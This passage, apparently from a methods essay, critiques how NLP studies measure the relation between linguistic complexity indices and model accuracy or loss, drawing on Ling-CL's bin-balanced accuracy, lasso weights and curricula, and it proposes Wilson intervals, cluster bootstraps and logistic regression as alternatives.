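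The results for sentence length were less consistent. Within each dataset, accuracy differed between sentence-length bins, and the pattern was largely similar across the twelve models. When Fu and colleagues tested each model separately across the six datasets, the differences between bins were no longer statistically significant. Sentence length therefore seems to have reflected something different in each dataset. Agreement among models on a single dataset is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models are tested on the same sentences. A few very hard long sentences would lower every model's accuracy in the same bin.

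The direction of a trend can reverse between translations of the same test. In *XTREME-R*, a benchmark covering 50 languages, Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021) divided questions about short passages into four groups, from extra-small to extra-large, separately by the length of the answer, the question and the passage. The model ERNIE-M did best on the shortest answers and worst on the longest in almost every language they examined, with a gap of more than 40 points in Greek. But it did better with long questions and passages in Chinese, and with short ones in Hindi. The questions were translations of each other, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain the reversal.

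Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction*, addressed the problem of bins with few or no samples. They give the example of a model that scores 93, 91 and 89 on names of up to five words and 75 on longer ones. Nobody could reliably measure its score on names of more than seven words, because a test set contains hardly any. They proposed predicting the missing score from the results for other models, datasets and bins. Their best method had a typical error of 5.5 points on this task, compared with 20.9 for guessing the average. That error is still larger than many of the trends a difficulty probe is meant to detect. All the methods were also overconfident, and they did worst in some of the extreme bins, including the one for long names.

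### Bin-balanced accuracy

When most test samples are easy, ordinary accuracy can hide a model's failure on the rare hard ones. For example, a test might have 950 samples made of common words, on which a model is right 92% of the time, and 50 samples made of rare words, on which it is right 50% of the time. Its ordinary accuracy is 89.9%. Its bin-balanced accuracy, the mean of the bins' accuracies, is only (92 + 50)/2 = 71%. This is the accuracy we would expect on a test with equal numbers of samples from every bin.

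Elgaar and Amiri proposed such a score because they were concerned about "linguistic disparity", their term for an uneven distribution of complexity within a dataset. They call the score "balanced accuracy", but that name usually refers to an average over the possible answers. For example, *balanced_accuracy_score* in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, computes the model's accuracy separately on entailment, neutral and contradiction samples, then takes the mean.

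*Ling-CL* is not entirely clear about how binning and balancing combine. Elgaar and Amiri say the opening verb-variation plot shows balanced accuracy computed separately for each bin, which suggests averaging over answer classes within a bin. Elsewhere they describe partitioning a dataset and computing balanced accuracy on the resulting groups. In their code repository, they call the score "Binned Balanced Accuracy" and compute it with a function named calc_bal_acc, but the accompanying instructions do not include a formula. Plain and class-balanced accuracy can differ greatly. If a bin has 80 entailment pairs, 10 neutral pairs and 10 contradictions, a model that always answers "entailment" has a plain accuracy of 80% in that bin and a class-balanced accuracy of 33%.

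The choice of bins also matters more than it does for a plot. When every bin holds the same number of samples, the mean of their plain accuracies is simply ordinary accuracy, so equal-count bins defeat the purpose. The score does something new only when the bins are unequal, as equal-width bins on a skewed index usually are. Those are also the bins most likely to contain a handful of samples, and each of these samples then has an enormous weight. With *m* bins of *n*ᵢ samples and true accuracies *p*ᵢ, the sampling variance of the score is

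(1/*m*²) × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*ᵢ

A bin with one sample contributes a thousand times as much to this sum as a bin with the same true accuracy and a thousand samples.

### When one sample moves the score by 17 points

If five of six bins have an accuracy of 90% and the sixth holds a single sample, the score is (5 × 90 + 100)/6 = 91.7 when the model gets that sample right and (5 × 90 + 0)/6 = 75.0 when it gets it wrong. Neither score changes if accuracy within a bin is class-balanced instead of plain, because a single sample has only one class.

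These numbers are close to a result in *Ling-CL*. Elgaar and Amiri trained each model at least twice from different random starting points, grouped the test samples by word rarity, and reported the average score with its spread. Without a curriculum, the score on SNLI was 83.3 ± 8.42. If there were two runs and the spread is half the difference between their scores, one run scored about 74.9 and the other about 91.7.

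Elgaar and Amiri do not report how many samples each bin held, so the idea that a nearly empty bin caused this gap is an inference from their averages and spreads. Their other SNLI results support it. Seven of the 14 training methods they compared have averages between 74.4 and 75.2, with spreads below 0.6. The other seven have averages between 82.6 and 83.6, with spreads between 8.3 and 8.8, as one run near 75 and one near 92 would produce. This pattern fits a single sample that the models got right in 7 of 28 runs, but it fits equally well a few samples that the models always got right or wrong together.

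The same reasoning can be tested on the other datasets. The predictions in the table below assume that one bin has an accuracy of 0 or 100 and that the others match the model's ordinary accuracy. The last column gives approximate scores for individual runs, calculated from the averages and spreads assuming two runs per method.

| Dataset | Ordinary score, no curriculum | Bins assumed | Predicted scores | Approximate scores of the runs |
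| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 90.4 | 6 | 75 or 92 | 75 or 92 |
| ANLI | 51.4 | 5 | 41 or 61 | mostly near 40 or 60 |
| RTE | 81.4 | 6 | 68 or 85 | 67–71 or 85–88 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 6 | 53 or 70 | 54–57 or 72–74 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 6 | 79 or 96 | 75 (one run) or 91–93 |

The fit is very good for SNLI, ANLI and RTE. For CoLA and SST-2, the levels are about three points off, but the distance between them is close to a sixth of 100. The CoLA score is a correlation, which needs at least two samples, so its odd bin must hold more than one. The number of bins may differ because the program cut every range into the same number of bins and then ignored the empty ones.

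The average score on ANLI can conceal a large difference between runs. Without a curriculum, the score was 51.7 with word-rarity bins and 51.4 without them, and Elgaar and Amiri take such stability as a sign of the dataset's quality. But the spread of 8.21 implies that one run scored near 43 and the other near 60, which happen to average out close to the ordinary score. A small spread can also mislead, because it measures how much the score varies between training runs, not how much it would change with a different set of test samples. One of the loss-based curricula scored 75.1 ± 0.05 on SNLI, but the small spread probably means only that both runs got the same odd sample wrong.

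### The 4.5-point gain

Elgaar and Amiri report that their linguistic curricula averaged 77.9 in bin-balanced accuracy over seven tasks, 4.5 points above the best rival method. In ordinary accuracy, the best linguistic curriculum and the best curriculum based on the model's own loss both averaged 75.7, only half a point more than training without a curriculum.

Most of the 4.5-point gain comes from three datasets. The best linguistic curriculum beat the rival by 11.0 points on ANLI, 9.3 on RTE and 8.4 on CoLA, and by less than two points on each of the other four. If a nearly empty bin goes from all wrong to all right in one of two runs, the dataset's average rises by 10 points with five bins and by 8.3 with six. One such change in each of the three datasets would raise the seven-task average by (10 + 8.3 + 8.3)/7 = 3.8 points, most of the reported gain.

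Luck alone may not explain why the flips favoured the linguistic curricula. On RTE, three of their six runs reached the upper level, while none of the other methods' 22 runs did. On CoLA, five of their six runs did, compared with three of the other 22. Perhaps these curricula help with the most unusual samples. However, Elgaar and Amiri also tried several ways of weighting and combining the indices in their own method, and reported results for the best choices. They do not state which score guided those choices. If it was bin-balanced accuracy, they would have tended to select versions that happened to get the odd samples right. In either case, the evidence for most of the gain is a model's answers to very few test samples.

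This matters beyond one method because linguistic difficulty scores are common in curriculum learning. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) point out in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* that researchers who use these scores implicitly assume that they correlate with what is difficult for models to learn. A half-point gain in ordinary accuracy is weak support for that assumption, since the gain is small and a loss-based curriculum matches it.

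Elgaar and Amiri also grouped samples by loss instead of word rarity, and scores fell much further. The SNLI score without a curriculum dropped from 90.4 to 26.6. This drop is much less worrying than it looks, because loss and accuracy both measure how well a model answers. In a task with three possible labels, a loss above 1.10 means the model gave the right label a probability below one third, so another label had a higher probability and the answer was wrong. The losses here were averaged over the course of earlier training runs, so a high loss doesn't guarantee an error, but bins with high losses will still contain mostly errors. Giving these bins the same weight as the others therefore produces a low average for almost any model.

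The steps of a sixth also appear in these results. The SNLI averages cluster around 26, 35 and 43, as they would if neither, one or both of two runs had got the odd bin right. There may also be a copying error. On four of the seven datasets, the results without a curriculum are identical to those for a method that feeds the indices directly to the model, down to the second decimal of the spread.

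### Counts and intervals

The simplest remedy is to report the number of samples in each bin. Readers can then ignore an accuracy based on only three samples, and researchers can merge that bin with a neighbouring one before computing an average. Merging bins after seeing their accuracies can bias the result, so it is better to set a minimum sample count in advance.

The number of samples in each bin also matters when fitting the slope. Suppose five bins hold 200 samples each, all at 90% accuracy, and a sixth holds one sample that the model gets wrong. If every bin counts equally, the fitted slope is −12.9 points per bin, steep enough to put the index near the top of almost any ranking. If each bin counts in proportion to its samples, the slope is −0.13. Elgaar and Amiri kept the 30% of indices with the steepest slopes, so unless they weighted the fit, their rule could have favoured indices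 with a nearly empty bin at one end.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain each bin's accuracy is. The textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed accuracy and *n* is the number of samples. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many samples approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated results for which they knew the true accuracy. Even with 100 samples, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer samples. If the model gets everything in a bin right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval has zero width however small the bin is.

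Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports this advice: the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one, the Jeffreys interval, did best on simulated right-or-wrong data. The two formulas give very different results in small bins:

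| Samples in the bin | Right answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% to 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

Sampling error is less of a concern in large datasets if the bins are equal in size. Still, splitting the 3,200 ANLI validation pairs into six equal bins would put about 533 in each. At an accuracy near 50%, each bin's estimate would be uncertain by about plus or minus four percentage points, so a two-point fall between neighbouring bins could easily be due to chance.

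Bin-balanced accuracy needs its own interval. One way to get it is to give each bin's unknown true accuracy a probability distribution, then average over the bins. Brodersen and colleagues proposed this in 2010 for accuracy balanced over classes, and MathWorks' *Computing the posterior balanced accuracy* provides code for it. If all accuracies are equally likely beforehand, a bin with *r* right and *w* wrong answers has a Beta(1 + *r*, 1 + *w*) distribution. In the example with five bins at 90%, treating those five as exactly known, the score is 86.1 if the sixth bin's single sample is right, with a 95% interval from 78 to 91. If the sample is wrong, the score is 80.6, with an interval from 75 to 89. The two scores differ by 5.6 points, compared with 16.7 when raw accuracies are averaged, and their intervals mostly overlap.

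### Samples that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the samples are independent, which they often aren't. SNLI, for instance, pairs each caption with three hypotheses. If the index is computed from the caption, all three pairs have the same value and fall in the same bin, and a confusing caption may cause the model to fail on all of them. Three such failures are less informative than failures on three unrelated captions.

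A cluster bootstrap allows for this. The researcher draws whole documents (or captions) at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keeping each one's samples together, and recalculates the bins' accuracies and the slope. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models in games, compares this method with Wilson intervals on repeated trials that shared a game and a prompt. Resampling whole groups of trials gave intervals with a median width 4.1 times that of the Wilson intervals.

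Resampling does not give a reliable interval for a bin with few samples, though. If a bin holds one sample from a large test, about 37% of the resampled tests will omit it and leave the bin empty, and the rest will give the bin its original accuracy. When the answers in a bin are all right or all wrong, the bootstrap interval therefore has zero width, as the textbook interval does. In Elgaar and Amiri's clinical study, a category with five decisions, all missed, has an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson formula gives 0% to 43%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction for grouped samples failed when there was little data. A careful analysis needs both resampling by document and a minimum number of samples in every bin, preferably from many documents.

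### Curves and ceilings

A straight line fitted to the bin accuracies can miss a strong pattern. If the accuracies in five bins are 60, 75, 80, 75 and 60%, the slope is zero, even though the model does 20 points better in the middle bin than in the first and last. This could easily happen with sentence length, if very short samples lack context and very long ones are hard to follow. A rule that keeps only indices with steep slopes would discard such an index.

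The standard deviation that Fu and colleagues used would detect the curve, since it is 8.4 points here and does not depend on the order of the bins. But it can also be large by chance. If the true accuracy were 70% in every bin and each bin held 50 samples, the standard deviation would still be about 6 points. It is safest to plot the bins with their intervals before reducing them to a single number.

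Accuracy also has a ceiling, which makes trends on easy datasets look flatter. A fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 60% to 58% raises it by only 5%, yet both falls give the same slope. Accuracy near chance can also hide the effect of complexity. On a three-way task such as ANLI, a model that is already guessing in the middle bins will stay near 33% as the index rises, even if the extra complexity would hurt a better model. Comparisons of slopes between SST-2 and ANLI, or between an old model and a much stronger one, are therefore unreliable.

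### Regression without bins

Binning also discards information. It treats all the samples in a bin as equally complex, but may put two samples with nearly identical values in different bins. If the index is normally distributed and linearly related to the outcome, splitting the samples into two halves loses about 36% of the information about the trend, while using five equal-count bins loses about 10%. The loss is thus modest with a sensible number of bins. The arbitrary position of the cuts may matter more, because moving them can change the apparent trend.

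Logistic regression avoids the cuts altogether. It uses each sample's own index value *x* and estimates the probability *p* of a right answer from

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bx*

A negative *b* means that the model does worse as the index rises. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a fall from 98% to 96% is much larger than a fall from 60% to 58%, so the ceiling distorts the comparison less. A single sample with an extreme value can still affect the fitted line, but it counts as one sample among thousands rather than as a sixth of the result. Taking the logarithm of a skewed index, such as length, further reduces that sample's influence.

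In the basic equation, accuracy can only rise or only fall as complexity increases. Replacing *bx* with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, allows the fitted curve to have a hump or a plateau. The curve will be uncertain where samples are scarce, and an interval computed by resampling documents will widen there if the region contains more than a few documents. Bins are still useful for checking the fit. If the curve differs from the observed accuracy in a well-filled bin by more than sampling error, the equation is too simple.

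## How many indices are weighed against the model's loss

A slope or fitted curve relates accuracy to one index at a time, so another index might have predicted the errors better. Two indices can also rank the same samples in opposite orders. Vakil and Amiri (2023), in *Curriculum Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, give an example from a task where a model uses a sentence and a network of related genes and symptoms to judge whether the sentence reports a causal link between a gene and a symptom. One sample is simpler than another by the number of neighbours its gene and symptom have in the network (69 against 122), but more complex by closeness centrality (1.46 against 1.40), which in their version is higher for items far from the rest of the network.

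Elgaar and Amiri give every index an importance weight, ρ, which measures how strongly the index is associated with the model's loss on validation samples. Samples with high index values tend to have high losses if ρ is positive and low losses if it is negative. Each sample has its own loss, so this step needs no bins.

### Why the loss comes from validation samples

Networks memorise training samples, which is a problem with relying on the losses that training already produces, even though using them would save computation. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct labels of images with random ones. Standard networks still reached zero error on the training images, though they did no better than chance on new images.

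Memorisation also affects some samples more than others. According to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), networks learn simple patterns before they memorise. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), Horoi, Wolf and colleagues found that the late steps of fine-tuning pretrained image and language models went mostly into memorising a small share of hard examples. Training loss therefore becomes most misleading for the samples that a difficulty probe most needs to identify. If long sentences are hard and the network has memorised their answers, length no longer predicts training loss, even though new long sentences are still just as hard.

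Loss on unseen samples is a more reliable measure. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used it in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, on data that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained language models on one half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and averaged the results over three runs. For each of four models, this average correlated at 0.92 or 0.93 with the training step at which the model began to tell the two answers apart reliably. Wrong labels can also cause high losses, so they flipped the labels of the 40% of samples with the highest losses. These samples still harmed training, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main reason for the high losses.

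Estimating the weights from validation losses has a drawback when a curriculum uses them, because an index may relate to loss differently in the training data. In ANLI, for example, only the training data includes pairs that models got right, so an index could be associated with high loss in the validation data but not in the training data.

### A separate correlation for each index

The simpler way to get ρ is to compute a Pearson correlation for each index. Elgaar and Amiri first standardise the index by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

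*Z*ᵢⱼ = (*X*ᵢⱼ − *μ*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ

Here *X*ᵢⱼ is the value of index *j* for sample *i*. A standardised value of 2 means that the sample is two standard deviations above average, whether the index counts words or clauses. The importance weight is then the correlation between the standardised index and the loss *l*:

ρⱼ = Σᵢ *Z*ᵢⱼ(*l*ᵢ − *l̄*) / (*n* × *σ*ₗ)

where *n* is the number of validation samples, *l̄* is their mean loss and *σ*ₗ is the standard deviation of their losses. Suppose four samples have 1, 2, 3 and 4 verbs and losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. The correlation is 0.83, because the loss mostly rises with the number of verbs.

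The weights start at random values, and the program recalculates them every time it tests the model on the validation data during training. This gives a curve of ρ over time for each index.

A correlation is easy to interpret, but it has two weaknesses here. Loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can strongly affect the correlation. A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2 on that sample, compared with 0.7 for a probability of one half. The method also weighs each index separately. If long sentences are hard for the model, the number of words, the number of clauses and several readability formulas will all have high correlations, and the top indices may all reflect length.

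### A joint fit of all the indices

The other way is to predict the loss from all the indices together. The program looks for the weights that minimise

Σᵢ (*l*ᵢ − Σⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼρⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |ρⱼ|

The first part is the squared error of the prediction. The second part, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ. An index's weight stays at exactly zero unless a nonzero weight would reduce the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. This method is called the lasso.

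The effect is easiest to see with two overlapping indices. Suppose the number of words correlates with the loss at 0.30, the number of clauses does so at 0.25, and the two indices correlate with each other at 0.8. For simplicity, assume the loss is also standardised and λ is 0.2 times the number of samples.

| Method | Weight of the number of words | Weight of the number of clauses |
| --- | --- | --- |
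| Separate correlations | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Joint fit without a penalty | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Joint fit with the penalty | 0.20 | 0 |

With this λ, an index gets a weight only if it correlates by more than 0.10 with the part of the loss that the other indices leave unexplained. The number of words meets this condition, and the penalty lowers its weight from 0.30 to 0.20. That weight accounts for 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 of the correlation between clauses and loss. The remaining 0.09 is below 0.10, so the number of clauses gets zero weight. Samples with many clauses may still be harder, but the number of clauses adds too little once the model of the loss includes the number of words.

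Chance differences between samples can determine which index gets the larger weight. With 300 validation samples, the number of clauses would have the higher correlation in about one draw in twelve, and the weights would then tend to swap. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that, in the extreme case where two highly correlated predictors are equally good, the lasso tends to select either with equal probability. Counting how often repeated fits select each predictor can be even more misleading. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a case with two strong, highly correlated predictors and a weaker one unrelated to either. As the amount of data grows, the fits select each strong predictor half the time and the weak one almost always, so the weak one looks the most important.

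Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, note that the lasso may be unable to tell an irrelevant predictor from the relevant ones it correlates with, however much data there is. They address this by first ranking the predictors with a method that accounts for correlation, then penalising the high-ranked ones less. For a difficulty probe, a simpler precaution is to report weights for groups of related indices, such as all measures of length.

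If two indices are identical and their combined weight should be 0.20, the formula doesn't determine how to divide that weight between them. Splits of 0.20 and 0, 0.10 and 0.10, or 0.15 and 0.05 all give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the result depends on the software and possibly on the random starting values.

Elgaar and Amiri found that accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the joint fit than with separate correlations, but the spread was 1.9 points, so this is weak evidence that the joint fit gives better weights.

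### Two ways to shorten the list

Elgaar and Amiri also tried removing indices before computing the weights. One filter, the rule based on accuracy slopes, keeps the steepest 30%, or 144 of the 482 scores of a text pair. It removes indices with little visible relation to accuracy but doesn't account for overlap between indices. For example, corrected TTR and root TTR are proportional, so equal-width bins group the same samples for both. Their slopes per bin are therefore identical, and the filter either keeps both or removes both.

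This filter also makes some later findings circular. If a researcher keeps only indices that correlate with errors, the top remaining indices will correlate with loss almost by construction. The researcher needs new samples to confirm the relation.

The other filter deals with overlap directly. Elgaar and Amiri correlated every index with every other, used hierarchical clustering to put strongly correlated ones into groups, and kept one index from each group. Sixteen remained:

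- Six concern variety or the number of different words: TTR, mean TTR of equal segments, number of different words, number of different words in the first *k* tokens, adjective variation and the ratio of distinct verbs.
- Five concern word classes and clauses: number of verbs, verbs per token, nouns per verb, adverbs per sentence and clauses per sentence.
- Three concern unusual words: lexical sophistication, verb sophistication and a measure of how many films and programmes in the SUBTLEX-US subtitles contain a word.
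- Two, semantic richness and semantic noise, come from a topic model.

Even this list contains duplicates when samples are short, such as the two counts of different words. Correlations between indices depend on the texts, so a list without overlap for long passages may have some for captions.

Each surviving index also represents its whole group. A high weight for "clauses per sentence" could equally reflect another index in the group, such as sentence length if the two were clustered together. In their work on graphs, Vakil and Amiri grouped 26 indices into ten clusters by how similarly the indices ranked the training samples, then picked one index from each cluster at random.

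In the work on text, filtered lists gave accuracy 1.4 points higher than the full list, with a spread of 1.1. Elgaar and Amiri treated the choice of list as a setting to tune. Several of their published top indices, such as age of acquisition, are not among the sixteen, so at least some of those results come from one of the longer lists.

### From many weights to one difficulty score

A curriculum needs a single difficulty score *S* for each sample. Under the maximum rule, this score is the standardised value of the index with the largest ρ at that moment. If that index is sentence length, samples are scored only on their length.

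The rule chooses the index with the largest ρ, not the largest absolute value, so it ignores strong negative correlations. Suppose the number of clauses has a correlation of 0.15 with the loss, and average word frequency has a correlation of −0.40 because common words make a text easier. The rule chooses clauses, even though they account for only about 2% of the variance in loss and frequency accounts for 16%. It would be simple to choose the largest absolute value and reverse the index when its weight is negative. *Ling-CL* gives another formula, based on squared error, for the index that best fits the loss, and that formula could select a negatively correlated index.

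Another weakness is that the score can change abruptly. When two indices have nearly equal weights, a tiny change in either weight can replace one index with the other and reorder the samples.

The alternative is a weighted sum of all the indices:

*S*ᵢ = Σⱼ ρⱼ*Z*ᵢⱼ / √(Σⱼ ρⱼ²)

This handles negative relations correctly, since a negative weight multiplied by a low value gives a positive contribution. Elgaar and Amiri describe the result as having a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The mean is right, but the variance is 1 only if the indices are uncorrelated or their correlations happen to cancel. If *c*ⱼₖ is the correlation between indices *j* and *k*, the variance is

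Σⱼ Σₖ ρⱼρₖ*c*ⱼₖ / Σⱼ ρⱼ²

When two equally weighted, standardized indices correlate at 0.8, the variance of their sum is 1.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For 16 such indices with correlations of 0.3 between every pair, it is 5.5 times as large. Dividing the sum by its observed standard deviation would correct the inflated variance but not the double counting. If ten indices all measure length, length still contributes ten times.

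The maximum rule did better than the weighted sum by 1.9 points, with a spread of 1.9, and *Ling-CL* uses it for its main results. The difference may come partly from how the weighted sum is scaled, so this comparison is a poor test of whether one index describes difficulty better than many.

### How the score enters training

During training, the program turns each sample's difficulty score into a confidence *w* and averages the sample losses weighted by *w*, so samples with a high *w* have more influence on what the model learns. The formulas below contain the training progress *t*, which runs from 0 to 1, and a constant (β or γ) that sets how fast the curve changes.

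| Curve | Formula for *w* | Easy sample (*S* = −2) at the start | Average sample (*S* = 0) at the start | Hard sample (*S* = 2) at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(−*S* − *t*β)) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Negative sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(*S* − *t*β)) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian | exp(−*S*² / (2(1 + *t*γ))) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

At first, the sigmoid favours hard samples, the negative sigmoid favours easy ones, and the Gaussian favours those in between, which Elgaar and Amiri expected to be the most useful. All three curves move towards equal weights during training. The initial weights also depend on the scale of *S*. With a variance of 1.8, a sample two standard deviations above average has an *S* of about 2.7, so its initial Gaussian weight is 0.03, compared with 0.14 if the variance were 1.

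The bin-by-bin results showed that these curricula hardly changed ordinary accuracy. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (2025) reports a similar result for a small model pretrained on ordinary and simplified Wikipedia articles. Curricula based on simple difficulty measures were no better than random order, but one based on the articles' own "simple" label did help.

The curriculum complicates a difficulty probe because the weights determine which samples the model learns from, which changes its validation losses and, in turn, the weights. To study a model trained without the curriculum, a researcher can compute ρ throughout ordinary training.

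### Which indices came out on top

Elgaar and Amiri divided training into three equal stages and listed the indices with the highest average ρ in each, using the joint fit and the Gaussian curriculum.

| Dataset | Top three early in training | Later changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AN-Pairs | Tokens per sentence; age of acquisition; mean sentence length | Adverbs per sentence, corrected TTR and the ratio of nouns to adjectives replace all three |
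| GED | Corrected noun variation; tokens per sentence; nouns per sentence | The last two trade places |
| CoLA | Function words; T-units; T-units per sentence | Coordinating conjunctions replace function words |
| SST-2 | Complex nominals; noun variation; ratio of nouns to verbs | Verb variation replaces the ratio of nouns to verbs |
| RTE (premise) | Adverbs per verb; subordinating conjunctions per verb; verb sophistication | Adverb variation and adverbs per sentence replace the last two |
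| ANLI (premise) | Lexical verb variation; unique entities; unique entities per token | Function words in the hypothesis and a ratio of log tokens to log sentences come in |
| SNLI (premise) | Age of acquisition; Linsear Write readability score; Gunning Fog count | None |

Some of these results make sense. In CoLA, the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, and function words such as "the", "of" and "that" mark a sentence's structure. But reasons are easy to find after the fact. For AN-Pairs, where the model judges adjective-noun combinations, Elgaar and Amiri suggest that adverbs may alter the meaning of the adjective. They could have given an equally reasonable explanation for adjectives or verbs. A prediction made before seeing the weights would be better evidence.

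The list ranks indices by signed ρ, so like the maximum rule, it leaves out those with strong negative weights. For example, a measure of word frequency could be among the best predictors of loss and still not appear in the table.

Nearly all the top indices for the NLI datasets describe only the premise. In SNLI, such an index has the same value for all three pairs that share a premise, so it can't explain why the model's loss is higher on one of them than another. These indices may show which captions are confusing, but they are unlikely to capture what makes an inference difficult.

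Several top indices are also duplicates or nearly so. When a sample is one sentence, the number of T-units equals T-units per sentence, and tokens per sentence equals mean sentence length if both programs count words the same way. Both members of each pair are in the early top three, so the penalty evidently did not reduce each pair to one index. The weight of either member may therefore be an arbitrary share of the pair's combined weight.

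### How small the weights are

The most detailed figures are for AN-Pairs. Between the early and late stages of training, the weight of age of acquisition fell from 0.168 to 0.11, and that of tokens per sentence fell from 0.164 to 0.13. The weight of adverbs per sentence rose from 0.138 to 0.181, becoming the highest.

These weights come from a joint fit, so they aren't correlations, and squaring them (about 3% for 0.181 and 2% for 0.138) doesn't give the share of variance in loss that each index explains. If the losses aren't standardised, a weight of 0.181 means that the predicted loss is 0.181 higher for each standard deviation of the index, with the other indices held fixed. To judge whether that effect is large, a reader would need the spread of the losses and the share of variance that the whole fit explains.

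AN-Pairs also seems to be very small. Nearly all the accuracies Elgaar and Amiri report for it match averages of two runs on 96 test samples. For example, 71.9% is 69 out of 96, and 64.6% is 62 out of 96. If the validation set is about the same size, a correlation with the loss has a standard error of about 0.10. Trying many indices also raises the highest correlation expected by chance. Even if the 241 indices measured only 30 separate properties, all unrelated to the loss, the highest correlation would average about 0.2. Comparing these correlations with jointly fitted weights is rough, but it gives little reason to trust a difference between 0.138 and 0.181.

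A fake index is an easy control for this. Vakil and Amiri added one called "Random", which put the training samples in random order. Their method never chose it on one dataset, and chose it 8%, 12.8% and 17.6% of the time on the other three. They took this as a sign that the method tends to choose genuine indices. But if "Random" was added to the ten indices left after clustering, choosing at random would pick it 9% of the time, and two of the results are higher than that. For a difficulty probe, the equivalent control is to shuffle the losses among the validation samples several hundred times, recompute every ρ, and record the largest each time. Genuine weights should exceed nearly all of these maximum values.

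### Does a falling weight mean that the model has learned something?

Elgaar and Amiri take a fall in ρ as a sign that the model has learned to deal with the index. On this view, the model learned to handle words acquired late in life, and adverbs then became the main remaining difficulty. They conclude that their method can determine an order in which to learn the indices. Some of their GED plots fit this account, since ρ is high when bin-balanced accuracy is low and falls as accuracy improves. But accuracy usually rises and loss usually falls during training, so two curves can move together without one explaining the other.

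The ranking of the top indices was almost constant during training. If models learned one linguistic feature after another, we would expect indices to leave the top of the list regularly, but on SNLI the same three stayed at the top throughout. *Ling-CL* lists the largest changes in ρ for each dataset as percentages, which fit the AN-Pairs figures if one percent means 0.01 of ρ. On that reading, the largest change was about 0.09 on AN-Pairs, about 0.03 on GED and RTE, and below 0.02 on the other four datasets. The clearest example of learning in sequence comes from AN-Pairs, where noise is likely to be a serious problem.

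Elgaar and Amiri also grouped indices whose weights (ρ) followed nearly the same curve, and found that bin-balanced accuracy varied widely within each group. Accuracy was about the same for indices with a ρ of zero as for the others. A weight of zero could mean that the model has mastered a feature, that the feature never mattered for the task, or that the joint fit assigned its weight to an overlapping index. A fall towards zero is just as ambiguous.

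The reverse problem occurs with the number of different words in GED samples, where accuracy improved but ρ did not fall. Suppose the loss drops from 1.2 to 0.7 on samples with many different words and from 0.8 to 0.3 on samples with few. The model has improved on both, but the gap between them is still 0.4, so the index predicts loss as well as before. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that an index can remain predictive while the model gets better overall.

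Weights from the joint fit can also fall simply because the losses become less spread out. If we ignore the penalty and any overlap between indices, an index's weight is its correlation with the loss multiplied by the standard deviation of the loss. If the correlation stays at 0.2 while the standard deviation falls from 0.84 to 0.55, the weight falls from 0.168 to 0.11, as it did for age of acquisition. Long and short samples, or common and rare words, would still be as far apart in relative difficulty as before. Elgaar and Amiri attribute the shared shape of their ρ curves to the course of the validation loss.

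This cannot be the whole explanation for AN-Pairs, because the weight of adverbs rose while the other two fell. Long sentences tend to contain more adverbs, so a joint fit can shift weight from length to adverbs when a few losses change, which could explain the difference. Repeating the training with different random seeds and validation samples would show whether the shift is real.

A more direct test would track the losses of samples with high and low index values separately. *Complexity-Guided Curriculum Learning for Text Graphs* (Vakil and Amiri, 2023) comes closer to this with a method that ranks samples by each of its text and graph indices, checks the model's loss on the validation samples each index currently selects, and postpones further training on an index when those losses are low. The method therefore treats an index as learned when the model does well on particular samples,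 regardless of the correlation. It consistently favored text indices over graph indices, but the best curricula from the two kinds were equally effective, so an index favored during training is not necessarily more useful.

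## How wording is separated from task, topic and format

An index can have a large, stable weight because it correlates with something that no index measures. Court transcripts, for example, differ from photo captions in subject and in the reasoning needed to answer questions about them, as well as in wording. Such confounders can create, hide or reverse a trend.

### A trend that reverses

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. Half come with a passage that contains the answer, and the model must answer the other half from memory. Most of the questions with a passage are long, and most of those without one are short.

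| | Short questions | Long questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a passage | 95 of 100 right (95%) | 360 of 400 right (90%) |
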